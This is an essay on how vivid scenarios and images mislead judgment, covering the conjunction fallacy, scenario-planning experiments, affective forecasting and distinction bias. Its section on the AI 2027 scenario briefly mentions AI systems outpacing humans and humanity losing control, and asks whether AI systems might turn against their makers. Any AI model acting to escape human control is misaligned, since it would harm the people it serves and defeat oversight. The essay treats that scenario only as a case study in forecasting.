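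Suppose an official is asked whether a new bridge will open late. "Late" has a support of 20 and "on time" has 80, so the official judges the chance of a delay to be 20%. A colleague then unpacks "late" into four cases: a delay caused by a flood, a strike, missing parts or anything else. If these have supports of 10, 8, 7 and 5, the total is 30 and the judged probability rises to 30/110, or 27%, even though "late" already included all four cases. We would need a record of similar bridges to tell whether this shift is an error. If 40% of them opened late, the list made the official's estimate more accurate.

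A result from the Linda experiments fits this account. Tversky and Kahneman asked separate groups to rate statements about Linda on a scale from 1 to 9. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, and "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, although the two statements describe the same event. Merely mentioning something that suits Linda seems to have made the statement more believable.

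Part of the reason is that people can more easily recall or imagine things that fit a specific description. In another experiment, students had a minute to list seven-letter words. They found 6.4 on average that end in "ing", but only 2.9 with "n" in the sixth place, though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place. Other students estimated how many of each would appear in a few pages of a novel, and their typical answers were 13.4 and 4.7. Likewise, a future that somebody has already described is easier to call to mind than one the reader would have to invent.

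People who judge several detailed futures one at a time can give them probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Suppose a planner describes in detail how a high street could become a thriving market, a row of flats or a half-empty strip. If reviewers give these futures probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%, the total is 120%. At most one can come true, so at least one of the figures is too high, and reviewers can see this before they know the outcome. If the planner describes only the thriving market, its probability may be just as inflated, but reviewers have no other figures to add to it that would show the error.

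Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, worry that detailed stories can mislead military planners, since governments commission stories about future wars. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's argument that 90% of the nuclear war scenarios at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, although such an attack was highly unlikely. This figure shows what the planners spent their time on, but doesn't measure how likely they thought a surprise attack was. Their attention to it still had consequences, because preparing for a surprise attack meant keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely.

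### Plausible or probable

People who plan for future energy use and carbon emissions need projections for decades ahead, but past projections have been systematically overconfident. Many analysts now write several detailed storylines about plausible futures, usually without giving them probabilities. They hope that reading several stories will make readers less sure of any one future.

Critics think storylines probably worsen overconfidence. The more detail a storyline contains, the more probable it seems to most people, and the harder they find it to imagine other routes to the same outcome. For example, a storyline might reach low emissions in 2050 through cheap solar power and a global carbon tax. A reader absorbed in it may forget that a long recession or a wave of nuclear construction could also produce low emissions, and so underestimate the chance of low emissions. Likewise, if four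 storylines end with emissions between 30 and 60 billion tonnes, readers may treat those figures as limits, though nobody chose them for that purpose. These criticisms apply general findings about judgment to energy planning, and are not based on measurements of what users of energy scenarios believe.

Scenario planners reply that they never claimed the stories were probable. In *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, Tetlock and Scoblic (2021) report the planners' view that there are so many possible futures that we can imagine them only in terms of plausibility. The distinction is sound, since the ten-step tram story is entirely plausible but 35% likely. A story can also be useful when its probability is tiny. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, which revealed that hospitals had no spare capacity for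 a sudden wave of patients. That weakness would matter in many other emergencies too.

Most reviewers, however, have to choose between proposals. A city that can afford either a flood wall or a tram line has to weigh the chance of a flood. If the scenarios don't include a probability, the reviewers will supply their own, even if only implicitly, by choosing the wall. Tetlock and Scoblic suggest combining scenarios with probabilistic forecasts. Several commentators doubted that this is possible under deep uncertainty, when perhaps nobody can assign meaningful probabilities to the outcomes.

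The planners' reply works only if readers distinguish plausibility from probability. Many of the Istanbul forecasters worked with scenarios and still rated the better story as more probable, which gives some reason to doubt that readers do. But Tversky and Kahneman had asked them for probabilities, so we can't tell whether they would have confused the two while reading a scenario for ideas. Montgomery and Nelson write that frightened people tend to treat a possible danger as a probable one. A direct test would give two groups the same storyline in more and less detailed versions, tell only one group that it is plausible rather than likely, and ask both how probable it is. If the warning works, extra detail should not raise the warned group's estimates.

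### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a recent public example of these problems. Published in April 2025, it describes in detail how artificial intelligence might develop over the next few years. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI systems that take over its programming and then its research, and the systems soon far exceed human ability. The story has two endings, one in which people slow the race down and another in which they don't and humanity loses control.

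AI 2027 is detailed partly because its authors thought claims about the future were often "frustratingly vague". They tried to be concrete and quantitative, even though this meant depicting only "one of many possible futures". Working out a whole story made them notice questions and connections they would otherwise have missed. Concrete predictions would also let people check, years later, who had been right. The authors said their goal was predictive accuracy, so they can't defend the scenario by saying they claimed only that it was plausible. They also wanted people to enjoy reading it, and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the material in an engaging style.

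In *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the scenario persuades through its storytelling rather than its forecasting. He compares it to the Linda problem and objects that it includes no probabilities for alternatives. To illustrate, he supposes that the darker ending needs eight independent developments, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight happening would then be 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

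That calculation is much weaker than the objection it illustrates. The developments are not independent, because an AI that programs extremely well makes rapid progress in AI research more likely. If each of the eight had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all eight would be about 6%, more than a billion times the original figure. Anyone can make an outcome look impossible by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a low probability. Humanity might also lose control of AI by some route other than the one in the story, just as the trams might fill up after a late grant.

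Marcus has a stronger case when he complains that the scenario's thriller-like main text never conveys the doubts in its appendix. The appendix contained three forecasts of when AI would program better than the best humans, and only one put the chance of this happening by 2027 as high as 50%.

Some readers did miss them. In November 2025, the authors added a note to the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work), but that their median estimates were later. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 50% after that or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives in another year or never, and the median is the end of 2029. A story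 has to use one date, and readers can easily take it for the date the author expects. According to Longterm Wiki, the authors had to correct news reports in January 2026 that had misrepresented their forecasts. This isn't a controlled test, and journalists may have had other reasons to simplify, but it suggests that a disclaimer doesn't always stop readers from mistaking a vivid story for a forecast.

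The date in the story also stayed the same while the authors' expectations moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate for when an AI could replace a leading company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A scenario can keep circulating after its makers have revised it, just as an old rendering of Hudson Yards can.

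The defence that concrete claims can be checked has held up well, because people have checked them. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the authors' own organisation compared the first part of the story with events:

| In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on a programming test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
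| A company reaches a value of $500 billion in June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |

They estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as in the story, so a year of fictional progress took about a year and a half. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of those predictions concerned computing power, and they preferred to weight the categories equally. By August 2026, their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They judged the section on early 2026, about the automation of programming, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China's government had by then brought the country's AI projects together, but as far as they knew, this had not happened.

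Authors who grade their own predictions may be lenient, but outsiders reached broadly similar conclusions. In the spring of 2026, the *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and only four as behind. The other 22 were still "emerging" or not yet testable. The success rate is 51% if those 22 are included and 87% if they are left out. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had adapted *AI 2027*'s models and expected slower progress, had found the scenario far-fetched. A year later, it wrote that many specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

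Plainer forecasts were often less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that AI experts had expected too little, and that superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated it most. Marcus also underestimated the pace, expecting AI agents that could really advance AI research to remain at the demonstration stage for years. A reviewer who marked *AI 2027* down simply for being vivid would have had a worse forecast.

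The conjunction rule still holds here. The story as written has already failed, since China did not do what was predicted by mid-2026, but events have generally stayed fairly close to it. Its authors estimate how fast reality is moving compared with the story and adjust their forecasts to match. A vaguer scenario would have been harder to refute but less useful for this.

It is only one scenario, though, and a famous one. Kokotajlo wrote another in 2021. By the authors' account, it got many things wrong but correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Two good results from the same forecaster are better evidence of his skill than of the accuracy of detailed stories in general, and we rarely hear about scenarios that quickly proved wrong.

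Accurate early chapters also provide only limited evidence about the ending. Each step that comes true makes the whole story more likely. Once five of the tram story's ten steps have happened, the probability of the whole story rises from 35% to 0.9⁵, or 59%. But the remaining steps still need evidence of their own. A correct prediction of an AI company's revenue is good evidence that the forecasters understood the industry, but much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would turn against the people who made them.

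## What scenario exercises do to expert judgment

*AI 2027* tells one main story, whereas scenario planners usually write three or four. Suppose a port has to decide whether to build a rail link. Its planners list the forces that could affect freight and choose the two that seem most uncertain and most important, perhaps the volume of foreign trade and the price of fuel. Each could be high or low, which gives four combinations, and the planners write a narrative for each. Experts then judge the rail link and its alternatives in all four futures. They might find that the link is useful whenever fuel is expensive, but wasteful if fuel is cheap and trade is low.

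*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, by Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, describes the usual version of scenario planning. For each uncertainty, planners choose the two most extreme outcomes they still find plausible.

American and French government agencies began using scenarios in the 1950s. The oil company Shell took them up in the late 1960s, and its quick response to the 1973 oil crisis made them famous. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenarios. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment, all conducted with students.

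### Wider ranges, greater confidence

Two of those experiments seem to contradict each other. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993), MBA students forecast quantities related to strategic issues they had chosen, such as market share, and gave a range they were 90% sure would contain the true value. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

That was probably an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. To confirm it, we would need to know how often the true values fell inside the ranges. If only 60% did before the exercise, widening the ranges would help until 90% did, but widening them further would only make them vaguer.

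Schoemaker suggests that scenarios use one bias to counteract another. Because of the conjunction fallacy, a detailed story about an extreme future may persuade an overconfident manager to take that future seriously.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, then asked them to forecast a quantity, such as the murder rate in Chicago, over the next fifty years. Students who had read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who had read none, and students who had read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who had read one.

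The experiments differed in ways that could explain this. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students may have widened their ranges because they were answering for a second time, or because they guessed the purpose of the exercise. His students also knew more about their topics. Reading almost anything about murder in Chicago may make someone who knows little about it feel better informed, while people who know a market well may mostly learn what could go wrong.

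The third difference is what the researchers measured. A range shows which values a person thinks possible, while a confidence rating shows how much the person trusts a particular forecast. Someone could decide that the number of murders might be anywhere from 300 to 1,200 and still feel more confident than before that 700 is the best guess. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both, and found that the number and type of scenarios affected the students' uncertainty, even though a second scenario did not reduce their confidence. The two studies may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

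Considering more possibilities can make people more overconfident. In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict sports results or other participants' preferences, and to state how likely every possible outcome was. Stating these likelihoods usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. The researchers had expected it to reduce overconfidence.

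### Transport experts and thirty-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied people who give this kind of advice professionally. They ran three workshops at American transport agencies, which invited freight executives, government planners, academics and others to help set investment priorities for the next 30 years. The investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports, were real, and the agencies promised to consider the experts' views.

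In the first two workshops, the experts answered the same questions three times. A few days beforehand, they said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, while giving every scenario a similar mix of shippers, carriers, planners and others. The experts read about it at home, and on the morning of the workshop they watched a video about it and discussed it in their groups. Each expert then divided 100 points among the investments by how useful they would be in that future, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and answered the original questions again. In the afternoon they saw all the scenarios and heard every group's verdicts, then answered a third time.

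In Study I, at a state transport department, experts changed their advice, their confidence in it or both in 55% of 343 judgments between their first and last answers. In Study II, at a seaport, 69.5% of 285 judgments changed. Overall confidence barely changed, however. In Study II it averaged 0.811 before the exercise and 0.814 after it, where 0.5 means a fifty-fifty guess and 1 means certainty. In Study I, experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgments both times.

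The average doesn't show that some experts became more confident and others less. If one expert goes from 70% to 90% sure and another goes from 90% to 70%, the average is still 80%. The advice also changed a little in Study I, where the share of judgments in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%.

Because the workshops had no control group, we can't tell how many of these changes the scenarios caused. People often answer a difficult question slightly differently a few days later. More judgments changed in Study II, perhaps because its seven levels of confidence would have recorded smaller changes than the four in Study I.

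The answers given after a single scenario are more revealing. In Study II, 288 of 404 judgments (71%) changed between the first questionnaire and the second. Phadnis and colleagues used each group's points and vetoes to classify the investments as useful, wasteful or neither in that group's scenario, then checked which way the changed judgments had moved:

| Verdict on the investment in the expert's scenario | Changed judgments | Became more favourable |
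|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 63% |
| Neither | 156 | 48% |
| Wasteful | 70 | 31% |

Study I gave similar results. The experts were advising on the actual next 30 years, but their advice tended to follow the scenario they had received.

The random assignment makes this more convincing. A news story about trade could have changed experts' minds during those few days, but it should have affected every group in much the same way, so it would not explain why experts became keener on whatever suited the future they were assigned. The design allows a comparison of one scenario with another, but not with having no scenario.

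Even so, the table is an imperfect test because it combines all the investments, including any that every group found useful. Discussing those for a morning might have raised their ratings whatever the scenario. The verdicts also came from the same experts whose opinions the researchers were measuring, and those experts had seen one another's votes. A better test would compare, for each investment, the advice of experts who had received different scenarios.

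If the scenario did cause the difference, the difference was an error, because the scenarios were assigned by lot and so gave the experts no evidence about which future was more likely. Suppose a rail link would gain $100 million if trade grows and lose $100 million if it shrinks, and an expert thinks these equally likely. The expected gain is zero. If a morning spent on the growth scenario raises the expert's probability of growth to 70%, the expected gain becomes 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = $40 million. A colleague who spent the morning on the opposite scenario could arrive at an expected loss of $40 million, and the two would then disagree about whether to build the link.

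But a scenario may also give an expert a good reason they had overlooked. An expert who realises that the link could carry grain in a drought should rate it more highly, even if the scenario that prompted the thought is unlikely. Phadnis and colleagues did not record the experts' reasons, so their results can't separate these explanations. Nobody will know for decades which investments were worthwhile.

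Experts who began with the highest level of confidence changed their judgments much less often than the other experts, in about 36% of cases in both studies. In Study I, the others changed theirs in about 73% of cases. The most confident experts may have discounted a story that didn't fit their expectations. But part of the difference comes from the scale, because someone who is already certain that the agency should build a road can't become any more favourable.

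Study III, at a federal agency, tested whether considering several scenarios makes people prefer flexible plans. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four strategies, from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside money for that type (the most flexible). The share of choices for specific projects fell from 65% to 50%, while the share for the second most flexible strategy rose from 12% to 23%.

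Flexibility is valuable when planners will learn more before they have to commit, but money held in a fund doesn't help move freight until it is spent. The questionnaire identified which strategies were more flexible, and after a day of discussing different futures, some experts may have guessed which answer the researchers expected. Half the choices still went to specific projects, perhaps because the experts thought American roads and railways needed work in any future.

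### When opposite scenarios don't balance

An agency that relies on a single scenario risks getting advice that leans towards it. Adding more scenarios may not solve this, because people may still pick a favourite. In 2001 the delivery company UPS was considering four scenarios. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* reports that one of them, a deregulated and globalised market called "Brave New World", convinced managers to invest in retail locations. The investment may have been sensible, but it shows that a company can consider four scenarios and act mainly on one.

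Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked 68 business students to forecast next week's demand for six phones and tablets from graphs of the previous 20 weeks. The researchers generated the demand figures by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. One group saw only the graphs. Two other groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. All the students then decided how many units of each product to make, up to a total of 750.

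| Information | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from the production plan (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7, and the best possible plan would have sold about 696 units. The scenarios didn't make the students more cautious either. Judging by how sure they were of their forecasts, students in all three groups underestimated how much demand varied in 402 of 408 cases.

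The two stories apparently failed to balance because students paid attention to the one that matched the latest week. The last figure for Product K, a phone, was 99, which was low only by chance. The optimistic scenario praised the phone's features, while the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. A student who saw the dip could take the dispute as the cause. Using the statistical model that Goodwin and colleagues fitted to all the forecasts, we calculate that a typical forecast for this phone would be about 99 without scenarios and about 92 with them.

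The same kinds of stories raised forecasts after a good week and lowered them after a bad one, which no reading of the stories alone would justify. This would be true even if the benchmark was unfair. One could object that it was, because a dispute with a supplier had no effect on demand here, while in a real company it would be a good reason to forecast lower sales.

The students did not notice the harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, those given mild scenarios rated them 4.4 for usefulness in forecasting, and those given strong scenarios rated them 4.3.

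Scenarios can also interfere with one another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues) points out that, in principle, what someone expects in a bad future shouldn't depend on whether they have also read about a good one. But *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues) cites research suggesting that a second scenario can push a forecast too far in that scenario's direction.

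### When scenarios improve decisions

Several experiments have had better results. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described in different words. A manager might approve a factory described as having a 70% chance of success but reject the same factory described as having a 30% chance of failure. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this tendency. Since the two descriptions mean the same thing, choosing more consistently reduced error, whatever the right decision about the factory.

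Meissner and Wulf also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated that quality themselves. The forecasting students praised their scenarios while making larger errors, which is a good reason not to rely on such ratings.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) provides a more objective measure, using a business game in which a successful strategy eventually stopped working. Players who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had been very successful for them. But the game rewarded change by design. If the old strategy had kept working, the same willingness to switch could have cost players money.

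Scenarios also did well against forecasts in a direct comparison. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017), participants recommended a policy for managing a fishery to serve both the economy and the environment. The researchers randomly gave each participant a computer display built around either scenarios or forecasts. Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the results in a talk covered by Maven's Notebook in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios*. Of the 79 possible policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value, and both groups chose these equally often. The scenario group was more likely to choose one of the five that also performed well across a wide range of futures, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst cases.

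That is good evidence of a benefit, since the scenario group gained protection against bad outcomes without giving up expected value. The participants could also explore many futures on a screen and see how each policy performed, whereas the forecasting students had only two short stories and a graph, and had to work out what the stories meant in numbers.

### Coherent stories and accurate forecasts

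Wicke and colleagues checked predictions in scenarios against real events. In December 2015 they asked 40 students at a Turkish university to imagine that Turkey had banned all Syrian refugees from entering, and to write scenarios for the following six months. The students wrote 135 scenarios. They hadn't been asked for forecasts, but their first scenarios alone contained 176 of them. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later. The researchers searched news reports and other sources for January to June 2016 and judged 44% of the forecasts accurate.

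The 44% figure can't show whether writing scenarios helped, because there was no comparison group. The students might have done as well by just listing predictions. It's also unclear whether 44% is good or bad, since that depends on how hard the predictions were. About 78% of them were general. One, for example, was that other countries would help Syria, which was almost bound to be right. Correctly predicting a particular military intervention would be much more impressive.

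The researchers also rated 98.5% of the scenarios highly coherent, meaning that their ideas did not contradict one another. Yet as far as the researchers could find, more than half of the forecasts in the first scenarios did not come true. Checking a scenario only for contradictions will therefore miss many forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

### Asking for surprises

The usual instruction to imagine "plausible" extremes may not stretch people's thinking very far. To test this, Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 adults with degrees online in 2021. The participants studied diagrams of the forces that affect Covid deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, and received the latest figure for each. They then gave a high and a low value for a date six or twelve months ahead. The researchers asked some for "probable" values, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising"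 ones. The average gaps between high and low, combining the simple and complex versions of the diagrams, were roughly as follows:

| Wording | Median house price | Monthly Covid deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |

"Plausible" produced only slightly wider ranges than "probable", and for Covid the difference was not statistically significant. This supports the worry that readers don't distinguish the two ideas when planners insist that a story is merely plausible. But some participants did distinguish them when the researchers asked what the words meant, so readers may not treat them as identical.

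The word "surprising" more than doubled the range for house prices. The Covid result is less reliable, because a few very large guesses seem to have raised the average, and the difference from "plausible" was significant only on a one-sided test. Participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas a real exercise may take a group of experts several days.

Derbyshire and colleagues argue that the new wording would help planners anticipate extreme events. It did change the answers, but people asked for a surprising number will naturally give a more extreme one, even if they don't believe it could happen. The researchers did not compare the ranges with the actual deaths and house prices, although both dates had passed by the time they published. A comparison would also have to penalise ranges for being too wide. A range from zero to a million deaths a month would almost certainly have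 contained the true figure, but it would not have helped a hospital decide how many beds to keep free.

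## Predicting what a depicted future would be like to live in

Even if a town builds a park exactly as its rendering showed it, residents who fully understood the rendering may have misjudged how much they would enjoy the park. A rendering shows one moment, usually a sunny one, and people look at it for a few minutes while thinking about little else. After the park opens, they live near it for years, and on most days they are thinking about work, dinner or their children.

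Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, divide predictions of feelings into four parts: whether the feeling will be good or bad, which emotion it will be, how strong it will be and how long it will last. People usually know whether something will feel good or bad, and the Happier Lives Institute's review *Affective forecasting* (2022) reports no notable errors in those predictions. People are much worse at predicting strength and duration, and most often overestimate them, which psychologists call the impact bias. Residents are therefore probably right that a park will be nicer than a derelict yard. They are less likely to know how much nicer, which the council needs to know before it decides what the park is worth.

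Home buyers seem to make this mistake when they predict several years ahead. Odermatt and Stutzer (2020), in *Does the Dream of Home Ownership Rest upon Biased Beliefs?*, compared people's forecasts of their life satisfaction five years ahead with the satisfaction they later reported. People who moved into a home they had bought became more satisfied, but their long-term gain was smaller than they had expected. The later journal version limits this finding to buyers for whom the purchase was a main reason for moving, according to the abstract reprinted by Neuroscience News. Those buyers presumably had the home most in mind when they made their forecasts.

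### Twelve houses at Harvard

Near the end of their first year, Harvard students enter a lottery that decides which of 12 houses they will live in for the next three years. Some houses are near the centre of campus and have beautiful architecture and lovely rooms. Others are further out and date from what Dunn et al. (2011) call "more regrettable eras of architectural design". Every house has a dining hall and a sense of community, and students can live with their closest friends in any of them.

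Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) asked students about to enter the housing lottery how happy they would be in each house. The students expected to be much happier in the attractive houses, and based their predictions largely on physical features such as location and room size. A year later, students in desirable and undesirable houses were almost equally happy (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005, *Affective Forecasting*). The quality of social life in the houses predicted the residents' happiness, but the quality of the buildings did not.

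The students knew that social life mattered more, and said so when the researchers asked them directly. They seem to have forgotten this when they thought about particular houses, because the buildings differed more obviously than the social life did.

Ignoring what the options have in common is a sensible way to rank them. A student who will have the same friends in any house can choose by the building alone, but may then greatly overestimate how much happier the better building would make them. Suppose friends, food and coursework contribute 5 points to a student's happiness in any house, and a handsome building adds 0.2. A student who thinks only about buildings might expect the handsome one to add 2 points. The student would be right to prefer it, but wrong to dread missing it or to pay a lot extra for it. Dunn and colleagues suggest that house hunters who have viewed many homes may take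 out too large a loan for the same reason, though the lottery study did not test this.

This is unusually good evidence because Harvard assigned the houses by lottery. Where people choose their own homes, cheerful people might prefer attractive buildings, or richer people might be able to afford them. The result doesn't show that people stop minding damp walls or a motorway outside the window, though, because all 12 houses were decent places to live.

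Even an accurate brochure for the 12 houses would probably have made the error worse, by drawing attention to the features that turned out to matter least. Its photographs would show the brickwork, the rooms and the distance to campus, because dinner with friends looks much the same in every dining hall.

### Living in California

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, studied a similar mistake about whole regions. They recruited 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, and others rated how satisfied a student with their values and interests would be at one of the other universities. The scale ran from −5 to +5. The figures below show how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for differences such as ethnicity:

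| | Reported by residents | Expected by Midwesterners | Expected by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Climate overall | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives, but there was no real difference. The students correctly expected Californians to like their weather more, but wrongly assumed that better weather would make people noticeably more satisfied overall. When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for how satisfied students expected others to be with the winter weather, California's expected advantage almost disappeared.

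People who compare two regions think about sunshine, and then give it more weight than it has in residents' lives. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, and summarise the lesson as "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." Students also rated climate as slightly more important to someone in the other region than to someone in their own (3.28 against 3.06 on a five-point scale).

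This comparison is weaker evidence than the Harvard lottery because students choose where to study. Those who hate the cold may avoid Michigan, so the Midwesterners in the sample may mind winter less than most people do. Moving a randomly chosen person from Ohio to Los Angeles might therefore raise their satisfaction by more than 0.01. Participants also predicted the satisfaction of similar students rather than their own.

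If attention causes the error, thinking about the rest of life should reduce it. Before a big football game, students at the University of Virginia predicted how happy they would be in the days after a win. The team won, and the next day they were much less happy than they had predicted. Another group first had to imagine, hour by hour, what they would be doing on the Monday after the game. They made more moderate predictions, presumably because they remembered that they would still have to go to class.

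Such ordinary details are harder to imagine when an event is further away in time. In an experiment described in Wilson and Gilbert's 2003 review, when people imagined a good day tomorrow, they mentioned fun with friends but also a chemistry test, and when they imagined one a year away, they mentioned fun with friends and good music. Most buildings and parks open years after the public first sees the pictures, so people are likely to imagine them in this simplified way.

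Dunn and colleagues give the example of Canadians who dream of owning a lakeside cottage. They mention peace and quiet, fishing and sunsets, but are less likely to think of the mosquitoes, the late-night call about a burst pipe, or the long drive home with tired children. A photograph of the lake at sunset would be accurate, but most of these problems would be hard to see in it, just as the cost of the Lausanne street was hard to see in its videos.

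### Comparing options side by side

Reviewers usually compare several proposals but live with only one. Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue in *Distinction Bias* that this makes them expect small differences to matter more than they will. People can easily see that one option is bigger, brighter or louder when they look at two together, but when they have only one, they mostly notice whether it is good or bad and have no precise idea of how good.

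In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy they would be with each. The others considered only one figure. They all answered on a scale from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy):

| Copies sold | Students who compared all four | Students who saw only one |
|---|---|---|
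| 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 80 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 160 | 6.3 | 7.6 |
| 240 | 8.5 | 7.9 |

Students who compared the sales figures thought selling 240 copies instead of 80 would make them 5.2 points happier. Among students who each saw only one figure, the difference was just 0.7 points. Students were happy with 80 copies when they considered that figure alone, but it looked like a failure next to 240. A modest park might look just as disappointing beside a rendering of a grand one, even though residents would have been delighted with it.

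Comparison did not exaggerate the difference between selling no copies and selling 80, because students could tell that the first was bad and the second good without seeing both. Hsee and Zhang therefore expect the bias when options differ only in degree, such as a larger or smaller house, but not when one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. They also expect it to disappear when people know a scale very well. When they replaced the sales figures with grades from a professor, students gave almost the same answers whether they saw one grade or all of them.

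Suppose a town can afford one of two parks. The riverside site would provide four hectares, but most residents would have to take a bus to it. The old goods yard would provide three hectares within walking distance. A resident compares accurate renderings of both and rates the pleasure of a visit, taking off two points for the bus:

| | Riverside | Goods yard |
|---|---|---|
| Park itself, judged side by side | 9 | 6 |
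| After allowing for the bus | 7 | 6 |
| Park itself, once open | 7.5 | 7 |
| After allowing for the bus | 5.5 | 7 |

The resident votes for the riverside because its extra hectare looks impressive next to the smaller park. Once a park is open, hardly anyone walking through it thinks about how much larger or smaller it could have been, but they still have to wait for the bus, so the resident would have enjoyed the goods yard more.

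The renderings also show only one visit. If the resident would go to the riverside once a month and the goods yard twice a week, a year's enjoyment would be 12 × 5.5 = 66 points at the riverside and 104 × 7 = 728 at the goods yard. Even if going so often made each visit half as enjoyable, the goods yard's total would still be 364 points.

If residents could walk to both sites, the side-by-side comparison would lead the town to choose the right park, but the town could still overpay for it. It would expect the larger park to be 3 points better, when the actual difference would be 0.5. If it valued each point at £1 million, it might pay up to £3 million more for a benefit worth £500,000.

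These numbers are invented, but Hsee and Zhang report a similar real choice. They offered students at a Chinese university a 15-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a failure in their lives, or a 5-gram chocolate to eat while writing about a success. About 65% chose the larger chocolate and the failure, both for themselves and for others. The researchers gave other students one combination without mentioning the alternative. On a scale from −4 to +4, those who ate the small chocolate and wrote about a success rated their experience 2.41 on average, and those who ate the large chocolate and wrote about a failure rated it −0.71. Students did not enjoy the larger chocolate more than the smaller one.

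The students might have chosen the large chocolate for a reason other than happiness, such as getting more free chocolate. To check this, Hsee and Zhang asked 33 more people which combination would make others happier, and about two-thirds still picked the large chocolate. But value for money can also affect choices. Dunn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hsee with a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach and a small one shaped like a heart. 46% of people thought they would enjoy the cockroach more, but 68% said they would choose it.

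Replication results for distinction bias are mixed. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated two of the experiments with 824 people. The poem result replicated. The other experiment, in which people actually performed a task with pleasant or unpleasant words, did not clearly support the theory. FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other attempt.

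The poem experiment was imaginary, and nobody actually sold any books. It therefore shows that comparing options changes people's answers, but not that it makes those answers wrong. Experiments with real experiences can show an error, but only one of them has been repeated, and the result was disappointing.

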